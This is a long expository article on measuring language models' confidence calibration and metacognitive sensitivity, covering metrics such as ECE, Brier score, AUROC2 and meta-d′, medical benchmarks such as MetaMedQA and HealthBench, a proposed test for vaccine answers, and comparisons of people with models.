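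The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one at 95% adds 0.9025. The chatbot's score is about 0.148.

The area under the type 2 curve, or AUROC2, measures metacognitive sensitivity. "Type 2" means that the judgement is about one's own answer, not about the question. AUROC2 is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The chatbot's 80 right and 20 wrong answers make 1,600 possible pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 861 of them and the two are tied in 538, so the area is (861 + 269) / 1,600, or about 0.71, compared with an expected 0.5 if confidence were assigned at random.

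The two chatbots in the opening section, which were also right 80 times out of 100, show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Chatbot | ECE | Brier score | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.07 | 0.148 | 0.71 |
| Always says 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 60% when right, 40% when wrong | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1 |

The Brier score combines calibration and sensitivity, and here it gives the same 0.16 to two chatbots with opposite faults.

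Constant confidence also occurs in real models. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 100% confidence on a set of questions about medical images but answered 80% of them correctly. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.197, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.500.

AUROC2 tends to rise with accuracy. A measure called meta-d′ corrects for this. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

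d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. If a doctor diagnoses dementia in 84% of patients who have it and in 16% of patients who instead have depression, her d′ is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 1 − (−1) = 2. Her meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right from wrong diagnoses as well as hers does. If her meta-d′ is also 2, her confidence reflects all the information behind her diagnoses. If it is 1, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.5, and however good her diagnoses are, her confidence is much less informative than it could be.

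Tests of language models on medical questions seldom use meta-d′. In its basic form, the measure requires a choice between two alternatives, and it needs many wrong answers to give a stable result.

### Questions about an organ that doesn't exist

The best-known medical test of metacognition is MetaMedQA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues built and gave to twelve models. They reported the results in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025).

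MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each has four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The correct choices break down as follows:

- One of the four ordinary options is right for 1,096 questions.
- "None of the above" is right for 115, which the researchers had altered so that no ordinary option was correct.
- "I don't know or cannot answer" is right for 162. Of these, 62 are malformed, some because they refer to an image that isn't there. The other 100 are about the Glianorex, an organ that the researchers invented.

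Griot and colleagues also collected confidence scores to see whether the models were more accurate when they expressed more confidence. They measured missing-answer recall (the share of the 115 questions for which a model chose "None of the above") and unknown recall (the share of the 162 for which it chose "I don't know"). They found serious deficiencies in all twelve models, which gave confident answers even when no correct option was available.

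*Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) reports that GPT-4o was the best of the twelve models at admitting ignorance, with an unknown recall of 3.7%, or 6 out of 162 questions.

A doctor who had never heard of the Glianorex would presumably say so, and a model that answers anyway could be dangerous in a clinic. The paper's title says that models lack an ability, but they might have it and fail to show it.

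When Griot and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might be unanswerable, its unknown recall rose sharply, to between 44.4% and 51.8% depending on the prompt. The warning added no medical knowledge, so GPT-4o probably already had some information that marked these questions as unusual. Confirming this would also require checking that the warning didn't simply make the model choose "I don't know" more often for every kind of question.

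The exam format also encourages guessing. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) invented an organ, the Glianorex, to study how far multiple-choice exams reward test-taking skill. One question asks who is most likely to have a disorder of the organ. Option A is a man with a strong family history of the disorder and a relevant gene variant, while option B is a woman with neither. A student who had no idea what a Glianorex was might still pick A, which MetaMedQA counts as a failure.

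Hills put this question to GPT-4o in July 2025, and it chose A. He then asked, "Could you be wrong?" GPT-4o replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional, because the standard clinical literature didn't recognise it. It did the same for a disease Hills had just made up, so it wasn't relying on having read about the Glianorex.

But the follow-up question suggests that something is wrong. The first answer was flawed in all three of Hills's examples, so they don't show whether the same question would also make GPT-4o express doubt about a good answer. If a model always expresses doubt when asked, whether its answer is good or bad, it has no metacognitive sensitivity.

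The evidence fits a failure of control better than a complete absence of monitoring. GPT-4o could produce good grounds for doubt, but it usually didn't act on them unless someone prompted it. This distinction affects what developers should try to fix, but it does little to help a parent who doesn't know to ask. Griot and colleagues showed convincingly that the models they tested almost never admitted ignorance in an ordinary exam. Their claim that models "lack essential metacognition" goes further than that, and they acknowledge that multiple-choice questions can't reproduce the decisions doctors make in practice.

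### Varying the evidence instead

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, disputes the conclusion with a different kind of test. He wrote 45 short cases in which the patient had either Alzheimer-type decline or memory problems caused by depression. The cases pointed to one diagnosis strongly, moderately or not at all, and the information in them was clear, conflicting or incomplete. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, judged each case under three versions of the prompt, giving a diagnosis, its confidence, and whether it needed more information.

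The model's confidence mostly rose and fell with the strength of the evidence, averaging 85% in the strong, clear cases and 64% in those that pointed to neither diagnosis and also lacked information. The area under the type 2 curve was 0.876. The model was underconfident overall, with 78.4% average confidence and 93.5% accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.151, which looks like a typical result for an overconfident model.

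The exception was moderate Alzheimer's cases with conflicting information, where the model got only four out of nine right with an average confidence of 73%. A doctor who saw only the overall scores would not know that the model was overconfident in these cases.

The figure of 0.876 is very uncertain because there were only seven wrong answers, from at most five of the 45 cases. The same model did much worse on MetaMedQA, with an area of 0.582. How well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones therefore depends heavily on the questions, so a result for one set is weak evidence about another.

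### What newer models do on the same exam

The MetaMedQA figure for GPT-4.1-nano comes from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a reanalysis published in May 2026 that also tested GPT-5.5. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave the exam to GPT-6 Sol. The results were:

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% | 82.7% |
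| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| ECE | 0.276 | 0.062 | 0.146 |
| AUROC2 | 0.582 | 0.819 | 0.801 |
| Chose "None of the above" when right | 19.1% | 67.8% | 73.9% |
| Chose "I don't know" when right | 25.9% | 56.2% | 8.6% |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol are much better than GPT-4.1-nano at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, but GPT-6 Sol did worse than GPT-4.1-nano at admitting ignorance. The most likely reason is that the researchers prompted the models differently. In the May test, the models had to state with each answer whether they needed more information, which may have hinted that some questions couldn't be answered. GPT-6 Sol got no such hint. This explanation isn't certain, because the models differ in other ways too, but it would also explain why GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, did so much better than GPT-4o did when Griot and colleagues tested it without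 a warning.

GPT-6 Sol's low rate of "I don't know" answers had a large effect on its other scores. Of its 237 errors, 148 were on the 162 questions for which "I don't know" was right. On questions with an ordinary correct answer, it was right 94.6% of the time. Its calibration error on this exam therefore reflects how it handled malformed questions and questions about an imaginary organ more than its medical knowledge. Still, it gave at least 90% confidence to three-quarters of its wrong answers, and a user couldn't have identified those errors from its stated confidence.

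Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho mainly tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to fixed options and doesn't write text. Jev's ECE on MetaMedQA was 0.063, less than half of GPT-6 Sol's. But the two models did about equally well when the researchers accepted about half of each model's answers, starting with the most confident, as a clinic might if it referred the rest to a doctor. Of the accepted answers, 93.9% of Jev's and 94.2% of GPT-6 Sol's were right. GPT-6 Sol was overconfident, but its more confident answers were still more likely to be right, and it was more accurate overall.

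Overconfidence is also fairly easy to correct. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B, whose probabilities were far too high. Adjusting one number, which makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme, removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. The adjustment doesn't change which answer the model picks, so accuracy stayed the same.

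In Boie and colleagues' test, the best-calibrated models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 (ECE 0.060) and GPT-5 (0.063), and the worst was GPT-4o (0.127). Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration. Calibration varied even more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident and least accurate.

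That is discouraging for the parent, since vaccination is part of preventive medicine. Boie and colleagues suggest that answers in this field may be more open to dispute. Another possible reason is that public health programmes differ between countries and change over time. A model that gave the current American recommendation could be marked wrong on an older Indian exam.

These are averages, and calibration was much worse in some tests. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy for ChatGPT-5, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), four open models averaged 91% to 99% confidence on Spain's exam for trainee specialists, but their accuracy was 62% to 76%.

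Few of these tests measure people's confidence on the same questions, but the script concordance test has been used to compare models with doctors. The test-taker reads about a patient, forms a hypothesis, and then gets new information. The test measures how much their judgement changes. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that overconfidence often led models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, to do worse than senior residents.

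### When declining to answer pays

A model can protect users by declining to answer when its confidence is low. In the worked example, suppose the chatbot answers only when it is 95% confident and otherwise refers the parent to a doctor. It then answers 60 of the 100 questions (60% coverage) and gets 90% of those right. It withholds 14 wrong answers, but also 26 right ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm errors do. If a right answer brings a benefit *b* and a wrong one does harm *c*, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). The Spanish exam gives one point for a right answer and takes off a third of a point for a wrong one, so answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. This explains why *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* found that the models gained nothing by skipping questions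 when their confidence was low. If a wrong answer about a vaccine would do nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90%, so a model that has learned to answer at the exam's 25% threshold will guess far too often when a parent asks about the vaccine.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested whether models decline to answer for the right reason. They took two sets of medical exam questions and used four versions of each question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key facts removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini identified and removed the key facts.

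The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which collects enough of a model's most likely answers to include the right one 90% of the time. The more answers this takes, the less confident the model is.

Removing the key facts should have had a large effect on uncertainty. In fact it had much less effect than adding the abstain option did, though GPT-4.1 and some other models didn't follow the pattern consistently. Larger models and instructions to reason step by step brought little improvement. The models may have been responding more to the list of options than to the gap in the patient's story. (Some questions may still have been answerable from the remaining clues, which would make the missing facts matter less.)

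Parents who type a question into a chatbot don't give it an "I don't know" option. They also often leave out facts they don't realise matter, such as a medicine that weakens their child's immune system.

### Scoring answers in ordinary language

A chatbot replies in paragraphs, usually without stating its confidence as a percentage, and multiple-choice tests can overstate its accuracy. According to Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, OpenAI's o1 model solved 61.9% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases when it could choose from four options, but 31.1% when it had to come up with the diagnosis itself.

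To test calibration in free text, researchers have to decide whether an answer is right and how confident it sounds. They often use another language model for both. *AbstentionBench* (2025), for example, instructs a judge model to count a reply as declining to answer if it says "I don't know", expresses great uncertainty, or points out a problem with the question. A reply that takes the question at face value, without adequate caveats, doesn't count.

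An answer without cautious words such as "probably" may be no more likely to be correct than one with them. *MRI-Eval* (2026), whose tested models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, analysed 5,460 free-text answers about medical scanners from four models. Words that express uncertainty predicted errors no better than chance, with an area under the curve of about 0.50 for every model. The questions concerned physics and machine settings, so the result may not hold for vaccines.

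*Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models altered the degree of certainty in clinical texts even when told to preserve it. For example, a summary could turn "studies have not found a link" into "may be linked" and still be accurate in every other detail. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, so frightened parents may get less information about risk than calm ones.

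The most prominent test of free-text health answers is OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 realistic conversations. Doctors wrote its 48,562 marking criteria, and a language model checks each answer against them (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring. (They work for a company that sells a medical chatbot, so their account of the rules is more useful than their praise of their own product.) Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer's score is:

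score = points earned / total of all positive points available

In one example, a patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding after treatment. An answer gets 10 points for saying to call for emergency help at once, 7 for mentioning fluids, and 8 for giving the dose of the clotting treatment. It loses 10 points if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. The chatbot mentioned fluids but not emergency help, and gave no dose, so its total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, which was recorded as zero because any result below zero counts as zero. A scheme like this can make one dangerous omission outweigh several helpful details, which calibration error can't do.

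Answers earn points for cautious language itself. In another example, a user demanded a definitive cause for a headache and refused to give any more information. The chatbot replied that it couldn't diagnose the headache from so little, listed some possible causes and recommended a professional. It got a perfect score, with five points for appropriate caution and five for recommending that the user seek advice.

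That reply was sensible for that user, but a chatbot could give nearly the same one to every question about a symptom, including those with a clear answer. If a test contains only questions that call for caution, a chatbot that hedges everything will look safe. The test should also include matching questions for which caution is wrong, and take off marks for hedging on them. "Ask your doctor whether vaccines cause autism" leaves a parent with a doubt that the evidence doesn't support, even though the reply isn't dangerous.

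Doctors don't always agree on how to grade these answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the uncertainty came from missing information, but found no such effect when the medical question was unsettled. Perhaps doctors find it easier to agree that nobody has the answer than to agree on whether to answer now or ask the patient something first. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the variation depended on the particular case.

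Many researchers have people grade models' answers but don't measure confidence. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and grouped what the graders assessed into accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency, with no category for calibration. The panels usually had five members or fewer. Many research teams wrote their own marking schemes, so a "4 out of 5" in one study may mean something different in another.

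### Errors that matter more than others

All the calibration formulas treat wrong answers alike, regardless of how much harm they could do. At 95% confidence, a chatbot that gives the wrong year for the measles vaccine's introduction gets the same Brier penalty as one that recommends the vaccine for a child with a severely weakened immune system.

Some studies therefore grade harm separately. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes a benchmark called NOHARM, for which 29 doctors helped to assess answers to 100 clinical cases. The share of cases in which a model's advice could have caused severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. These figures measure potential harm, since no patient followed the advice.

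A model's confidence doesn't necessarily fall when the stakes are higher. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, three older models explained scans to patients and rated their own certainty. Overall, they expressed high confidence in 88% of their most serious errors. The rate ranged from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

An answer key can also go out of date. The CDC overhauled its childhood vaccine schedule in early 2026, so a test using a 2025 key could mark a chatbot wrong for giving the agency's current advice. A chatbot could also confidently follow one health body's schedule when the key uses another's, and a calibration test would record that disagreement as overconfidence.

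### A sound test for vaccine answers

A good test would start with questions that parents really ask, in their own words, and include cases in which the right amount of confidence varies:

| Kind of question | Example | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? | A clear no, with reasons |
| A real risk | Can the MMR vaccine cause a fever? | A clear yes, with how common and how serious it is |
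| Missing a fact | Can my son have the MMR vaccine on Friday? | States what would rule it out, or asks |
| Depends on the date or country | How many doses does my daughter need? | Gives the schedule, its source and its date |
| Unanswerable | How many people in my town will catch measles next month? | Says that nobody can tell, and offers what is available |
| Invented | Is the vaccine for a made-up disease safe? | Says that it can't find such a disease |

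The questions with a missing fact should come in pairs. In one version the parent mentions that her son is healthy, and in the other she says nothing about his health. If the chatbot gives the same caveats both times, it isn't responding to the missing fact. The researchers would need to replace the invented diseases after each test, because later models may learn about a name once it is published.

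Several experts should write the answer key independently and record the country, the date and the guidance they used. If the experts can't agree on a question, the researchers should score it separately as disputed. The researchers should also recheck the key on the day they run the test.

The chatbot should then answer as it would for any user, with its usual web access and no warning that some questions are traps. The researchers should run each question several times. They should ask the chatbot for the percentage chance that its answer is right in a separate step afterwards, so that the request doesn't affect the answer. Parents will mostly see words rather than percentages, so a group of parents should also read each answer and estimate how likely it is to be right. The researchers can put these estimates into the same formulas as the model's own to see how much of the model's confidence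 or doubt readers recognize.

Experts who don't know which system wrote an answer should mark it as right, wrong or declined, and grade how much harm an error could do. The report should give the expected calibration error (ECE), whether the chatbot was overconfident or underconfident, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, and the coverage and accuracy at several confidence thresholds. It should also count how often the chatbot hedged on settled questions and list every dangerous error made with high confidence. Results for doses and contraindications should appear separately from results for myths, since an average over both could hide a failure in one area, like the one Nazzal found.

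The test would have to be large. On MedQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the best models reached about 96% accuracy before Vals AI stopped testing new models for its *MedQA* leaderboard in April 2026. At that level, a model gets about eight of 200 questions wrong, too few to tell whether it is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Getting 100 wrong answers would take about 2,500 questions.

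Finally, some parents and nurses should answer a sample of the same questions using a search engine and state how confident they are in each answer. Without this comparison, the test could show that a chatbot is overconfident about vaccines, but not whether a parent would judge better without one.

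## Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

Outside medicine, researchers have compared people with models by giving both the same quiz and asking how sure they are of their answers. Football results and trivia suit such tests because nobody disputes the answers. Models are overconfident in much the same way as people, though some do better. It is harder to find out whether a model's confidence comes from monitoring itself or from recognising hard questions, and whether that confidence affects what the model does.

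### Asking a model about its own answer

Much of this research builds on the method of asking a model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and called the probability that the model assigns to "true" P(True).

The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. P(True) became more informative when the prompt included several of the model's other attempts at the same question. Conflicting answers are a good reason for doubt, as when someone notices that she has given three different dates for the same battle.

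Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate in advance whether they knew an answer. The models did this poorly on new kinds of task, but their estimates rose when the input included relevant source material or a hint for solving a mathematical problem. The question was the same with or without the hint, so the models were doing more than assigning each question a fixed difficulty.

### People and models on the same task

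*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports five comparisons of people and chatbots, run between November 2023 and March 2025. Participants and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, guessed what rough sketches showed, and answered two sets of trivia questions. They rated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many they would get right. For the sketches and the trivia, they made this estimate before and after the main round.

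The averages for the sketches and the first trivia quiz were:

| | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **22 trivia questions** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
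| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

In the drawing game, Gemini practised on five sketches and saw the correct answers, then predicted that it would get half of the next 20 right. It got about one right, but afterwards estimated that it had got 14. ChatGPT did as well as people, but it also became more overconfident after playing, while people's estimates became slightly more accurate.

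Oddly, Gemini's confidence in individual guesses was quite informative. Its AUROC2, the measure of metacognitive sensitivity from the previous section, was 0.74, compared with 0.79 for people. So it tended to give its few right guesses higher confidence than its wrong ones, even though its confidence in general was far too high. (It made only about 28 right guesses in 30 games, so the 0.74 is uncertain.)

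The study's results don't support a general rule that people learn from doing a task and models don't. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an account of the study from the researchers' own institution, Carnegie Mellon University, reports that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards, which is true of the drawing game but not of the trivia quiz. After the quiz, both Claude models made better estimates than before, and people did not. People estimated that they had got 9.7 questions right, although guessing between the two options on each question would have got them 11. In the other trivia test, about life at an unnamed university, a newer Claude Sonnet made slightly worse estimates afterwards.

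People were also worse at judging which of their own answers were right than sceptics imply when they contrast people with models. On the first trivia quiz, people's AUROC2 was 0.50, which is what random confidence would give. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.65 and Claude 3.5 Haiku 0.48. For the football games, people scored 0.52 and two early chatbots scored 0.55 and 0.60. Football results depend partly on luck, which limits how well anyone could know which predictions to trust.

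In the drawing game, people and ChatGPT tended to be overconfident about the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.91. On the trivia quiz, people's overconfidence on a question was almost unrelated to the models'. So when the parent asks a chatbot factual questions about vaccines, how hard a question seems to her may be a poor guide to how reliable the answer is.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

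*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) shows a clearer resemblance to people. It tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and answered 79% of the questions correctly. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems but mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. Psychologists reported the same pattern in people in the 1970s.

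People and models can be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even without vanity, if their confidence only loosely follows their accuracy. Suppose a student gets 50% on hard quizzes and 95% on easy ones, but expects 75% on the hard ones and 85% on the easy ones. She is overconfident by 25 points on the hard quizzes and underconfident by 10 on the easy ones.

Michael and colleagues invented a test called LifeEval to vary the difficulty of questions without changing their subject. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from US life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%.

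The five models sold as reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much better calibrated than the six ordinary chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Greater accuracy can't explain much of this gap, because the reasoning models' guesses scored only slightly higher on average (54.2% compared with 52.8%). Reasoning may not explain it either, because the researchers told all 11 models to work step by step, and the reasoning models were mostly newer.

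Good calibration doesn't imply good sensitivity. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which long chains of reasoning made models more accurate but worse at assessing their own answers. A model can also do well on LifeEval without monitoring itself, because anyone with a life table can calculate how likely a guess is to be right.

### When accuracy gets in the way

Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, reach a less favourable conclusion about models. In autumn 2023, 87 people answered 60 general knowledge questions about Japan, such as which lake is the largest. In December 2025, the researchers put the same questions 87 times to GPT-4, a model from 2023. A third of the questions had two options, a third had four, and the rest were open-ended.

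| | People: right | People: confidence | GPT-4: right | GPT-4: confidence | People: AUROC2 | GPT-4: AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Four options | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Open-ended | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

People's average confidence stayed within a few percentage points of their accuracy. GPT-4 answered questions about Japan more accurately than people did, but its average confidence was above 90% in every question format. On four-option questions, its confidence was higher for wrong answers (99%) than for right ones (96%).

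Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks robust metacognition compared with people, or at least that its metacognition works very differently. Their evidence on calibration is good. But GPT-4's sensitivity was significantly lower than people's only on the 20 four-option questions, and it got just two or three of those wrong in a typical run. All 87 runs put the same questions to the same model, so a couple of recurring errors could have produced the score of 0.40 even over that many runs.

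The difference in accuracy also makes the comparison harder to interpret. A person who sees a road sign clearly can read it and be sure of her reading. In fog, she is more likely to misread it and has less information for judging whether she did. Her metacognitive sensitivity falls because her view is worse, even if she monitors herself just as well.

In *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium whether each of a set of sentences was missing the word "the". GPT-5's d′, which measures how well it could tell, was more than twice that of either other model. But its ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which measures self-monitoring after correcting for performance on the task, wasn't clearly higher. Without that correction, GPT-5 would have looked much better at monitoring itself, when the difference was mostly in how well it did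 the task.

Across this task and two others, the ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, where 1 means that confidence reflects all the information available. These models' stated confidence therefore reflected much of that information, but not all of it. No people took these tests, so the ratios can't show whether people would have done better.

Yoshizawa and colleagues also corrected for accuracy by measuring how much knowing the confidence in an answer reduces uncertainty about whether it is right. Over all the questions, the reduction was 21% for people and 10% for GPT-4. On questions with two options, it was 21% for people and 27% for GPT-4. So people and GPT-4 still differ after the correction, and which does better still depends on the question format.

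### Is implicit confidence still the better guide?

The column from the Association for Psychological Science gives two possible reasons why a model fails to express doubt. The model may not detect that it is wrong, or it may have information about its uncertainty but leave it out because developers trained it to please people. If the second explanation is right, measures of implicit confidence should show uncertainty that is missing from the model's stated confidence.

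Older models often stated high confidence even when they were wrong. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B on 2,487 American medical exam questions. All of them stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, and chose multiples of five. The probabilities they gave to the answer options were more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A model usually put nearly all the probability on one option when it was right, and often spread it over several when it was wrong.

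The likely reason is that training affects the two kinds of confidence differently. Next-word training directly adjusts the probabilities, and a model that puts 99% on words that then don't appear gets a large correction. The model produces a stated number as it does any other text. To state an accurate one, it has to connect the words "80% sure" with how often it is right, and ordinary web pages contain no information about that.

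Stated confidence has since improved in at least some models. The reasoning models' stated figures on LifeEval were close to the actual probabilities, and Servajean and Servajean's ratios were also based on stated confidence. Implicit confidence has problems too. Liu and colleagues note that later training on human preferences can change the underlying probabilities. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer may mainly show that the reasoning has settled on that answer.

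Measuring how often a model's repeated answers agree avoids some of this, but the answers also tend to agree more often than they are correct. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so we don't know whether implicit confidence is still the better guide for those models. Even if it is, the parent can't see it and has only the chatbot's reply to go on.

### What training can change

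To improve a model's stated confidence, developers can train it to report an estimate based on repeated sampling. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. They had each model answer every training question several times, recorded how often its most common answer appeared, and checked how accurate answers with that level of agreement were. If answers with 80% agreement were right only 60% of the time, they trained the model to state 60% confidence.

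This worked well on new questions from the subjects used in training. For GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC2 rose from 0.52 to 0.67 on academic questions, from 0.53 to 0.77 on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.86 on trivia. The ECE fell from between 0.41 and 0.75 to 0.08 or less. The model's answers were no more accurate than before, so better answers can't explain the improvement.

When the researchers left out the step that converts agreement to accuracy, AUROC2 was about the same but ECE was much higher, at 0.23 to 0.40. Agreement is therefore a good way to rank answers, but converting it to an estimate of accuracy still requires checking answers against the truth.

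The gains were smaller on subjects the model hadn't trained on. Steyvers and colleagues used three existing tests: TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, LegalBench, and the medical exam MetaMedQA. They trained some versions of the model only to rate single answers and others also to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. The results for rating single answers were:

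| | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: AUROC2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA: ECE | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA: AUROC2 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| MetaMedQA: ECE | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench: AUROC2 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench: ECE | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The model's calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, even though the model got better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. This is a concern for vaccine questions because TruthfulQA is the closest of the three tests to the myths a parent might ask about.

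The sceptics' best evidence from this line of research was that training a model on either task alone didn't help it with the other. The results of training on both tasks together partly counter that evidence. GPT-4.1-mini improved at both tasks, and on new subjects it usually did better than the versions trained on one task. But Llama trained on both tasks was worse at comparing questions than a version trained only to compare them. If the joint training had given both models general access to what they know, we would expect both to improve.

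### Reading one's own state or judging the question

A model can predict its own mistakes from its past performance on similar questions, or by monitoring its own thinking as it answers. A teacher uses the first method when she predicts, after marking a pupil's homework all year, that the pupil will fail on fractions. The pupil uses the second when he notices, while working, that two answers seem equally plausible. Either method can produce accurate predictions.

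Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found signs of both in models. In September 2026, they reported training ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They compared this with the model's consistency, which measures how far the probability is concentrated on one option, right or wrong:

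consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy. The entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log *M*, when all options are equally likely.

Suppose a question about the measles vaccine has four options, and a model gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is about 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is a myth. Questions on which a model favours a myth therefore show whether its confidence tracks its accuracy or its consistency.

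Before training, the models' stated predictions were almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, even though the test questions covered different topics from the training questions. (After training, the researchers read the prediction from the model's internal activity instead of its words, so some of the improvement may come from that change.)

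The difference between predicting accuracy and predicting consistency showed up in particular subjects. After training on some kinds of arithmetic problem, Qwen3.5-9B predicted its accuracy on a closely related kind almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. After training on some medical specialties and being tested on others, its predictions correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on many medical questions that it consistently got wrong.

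Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on all the subjects. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic followed the models' accuracy on arithmetic questions, but followed their consistency on science and medicine questions. The less a question resembled the training material, the more closely the prediction followed consistency.

They interpret this as two forms of metacognition. A model that has learned how often it gets a certain kind of problem right is in the teacher's position, which they call third-person metacognition. They call it first-person metacognition when a model's confidence follows how concentrated its own answers are, because that signal is a property of the model's own state. Only the first-person kind carried over to unfamiliar subjects.

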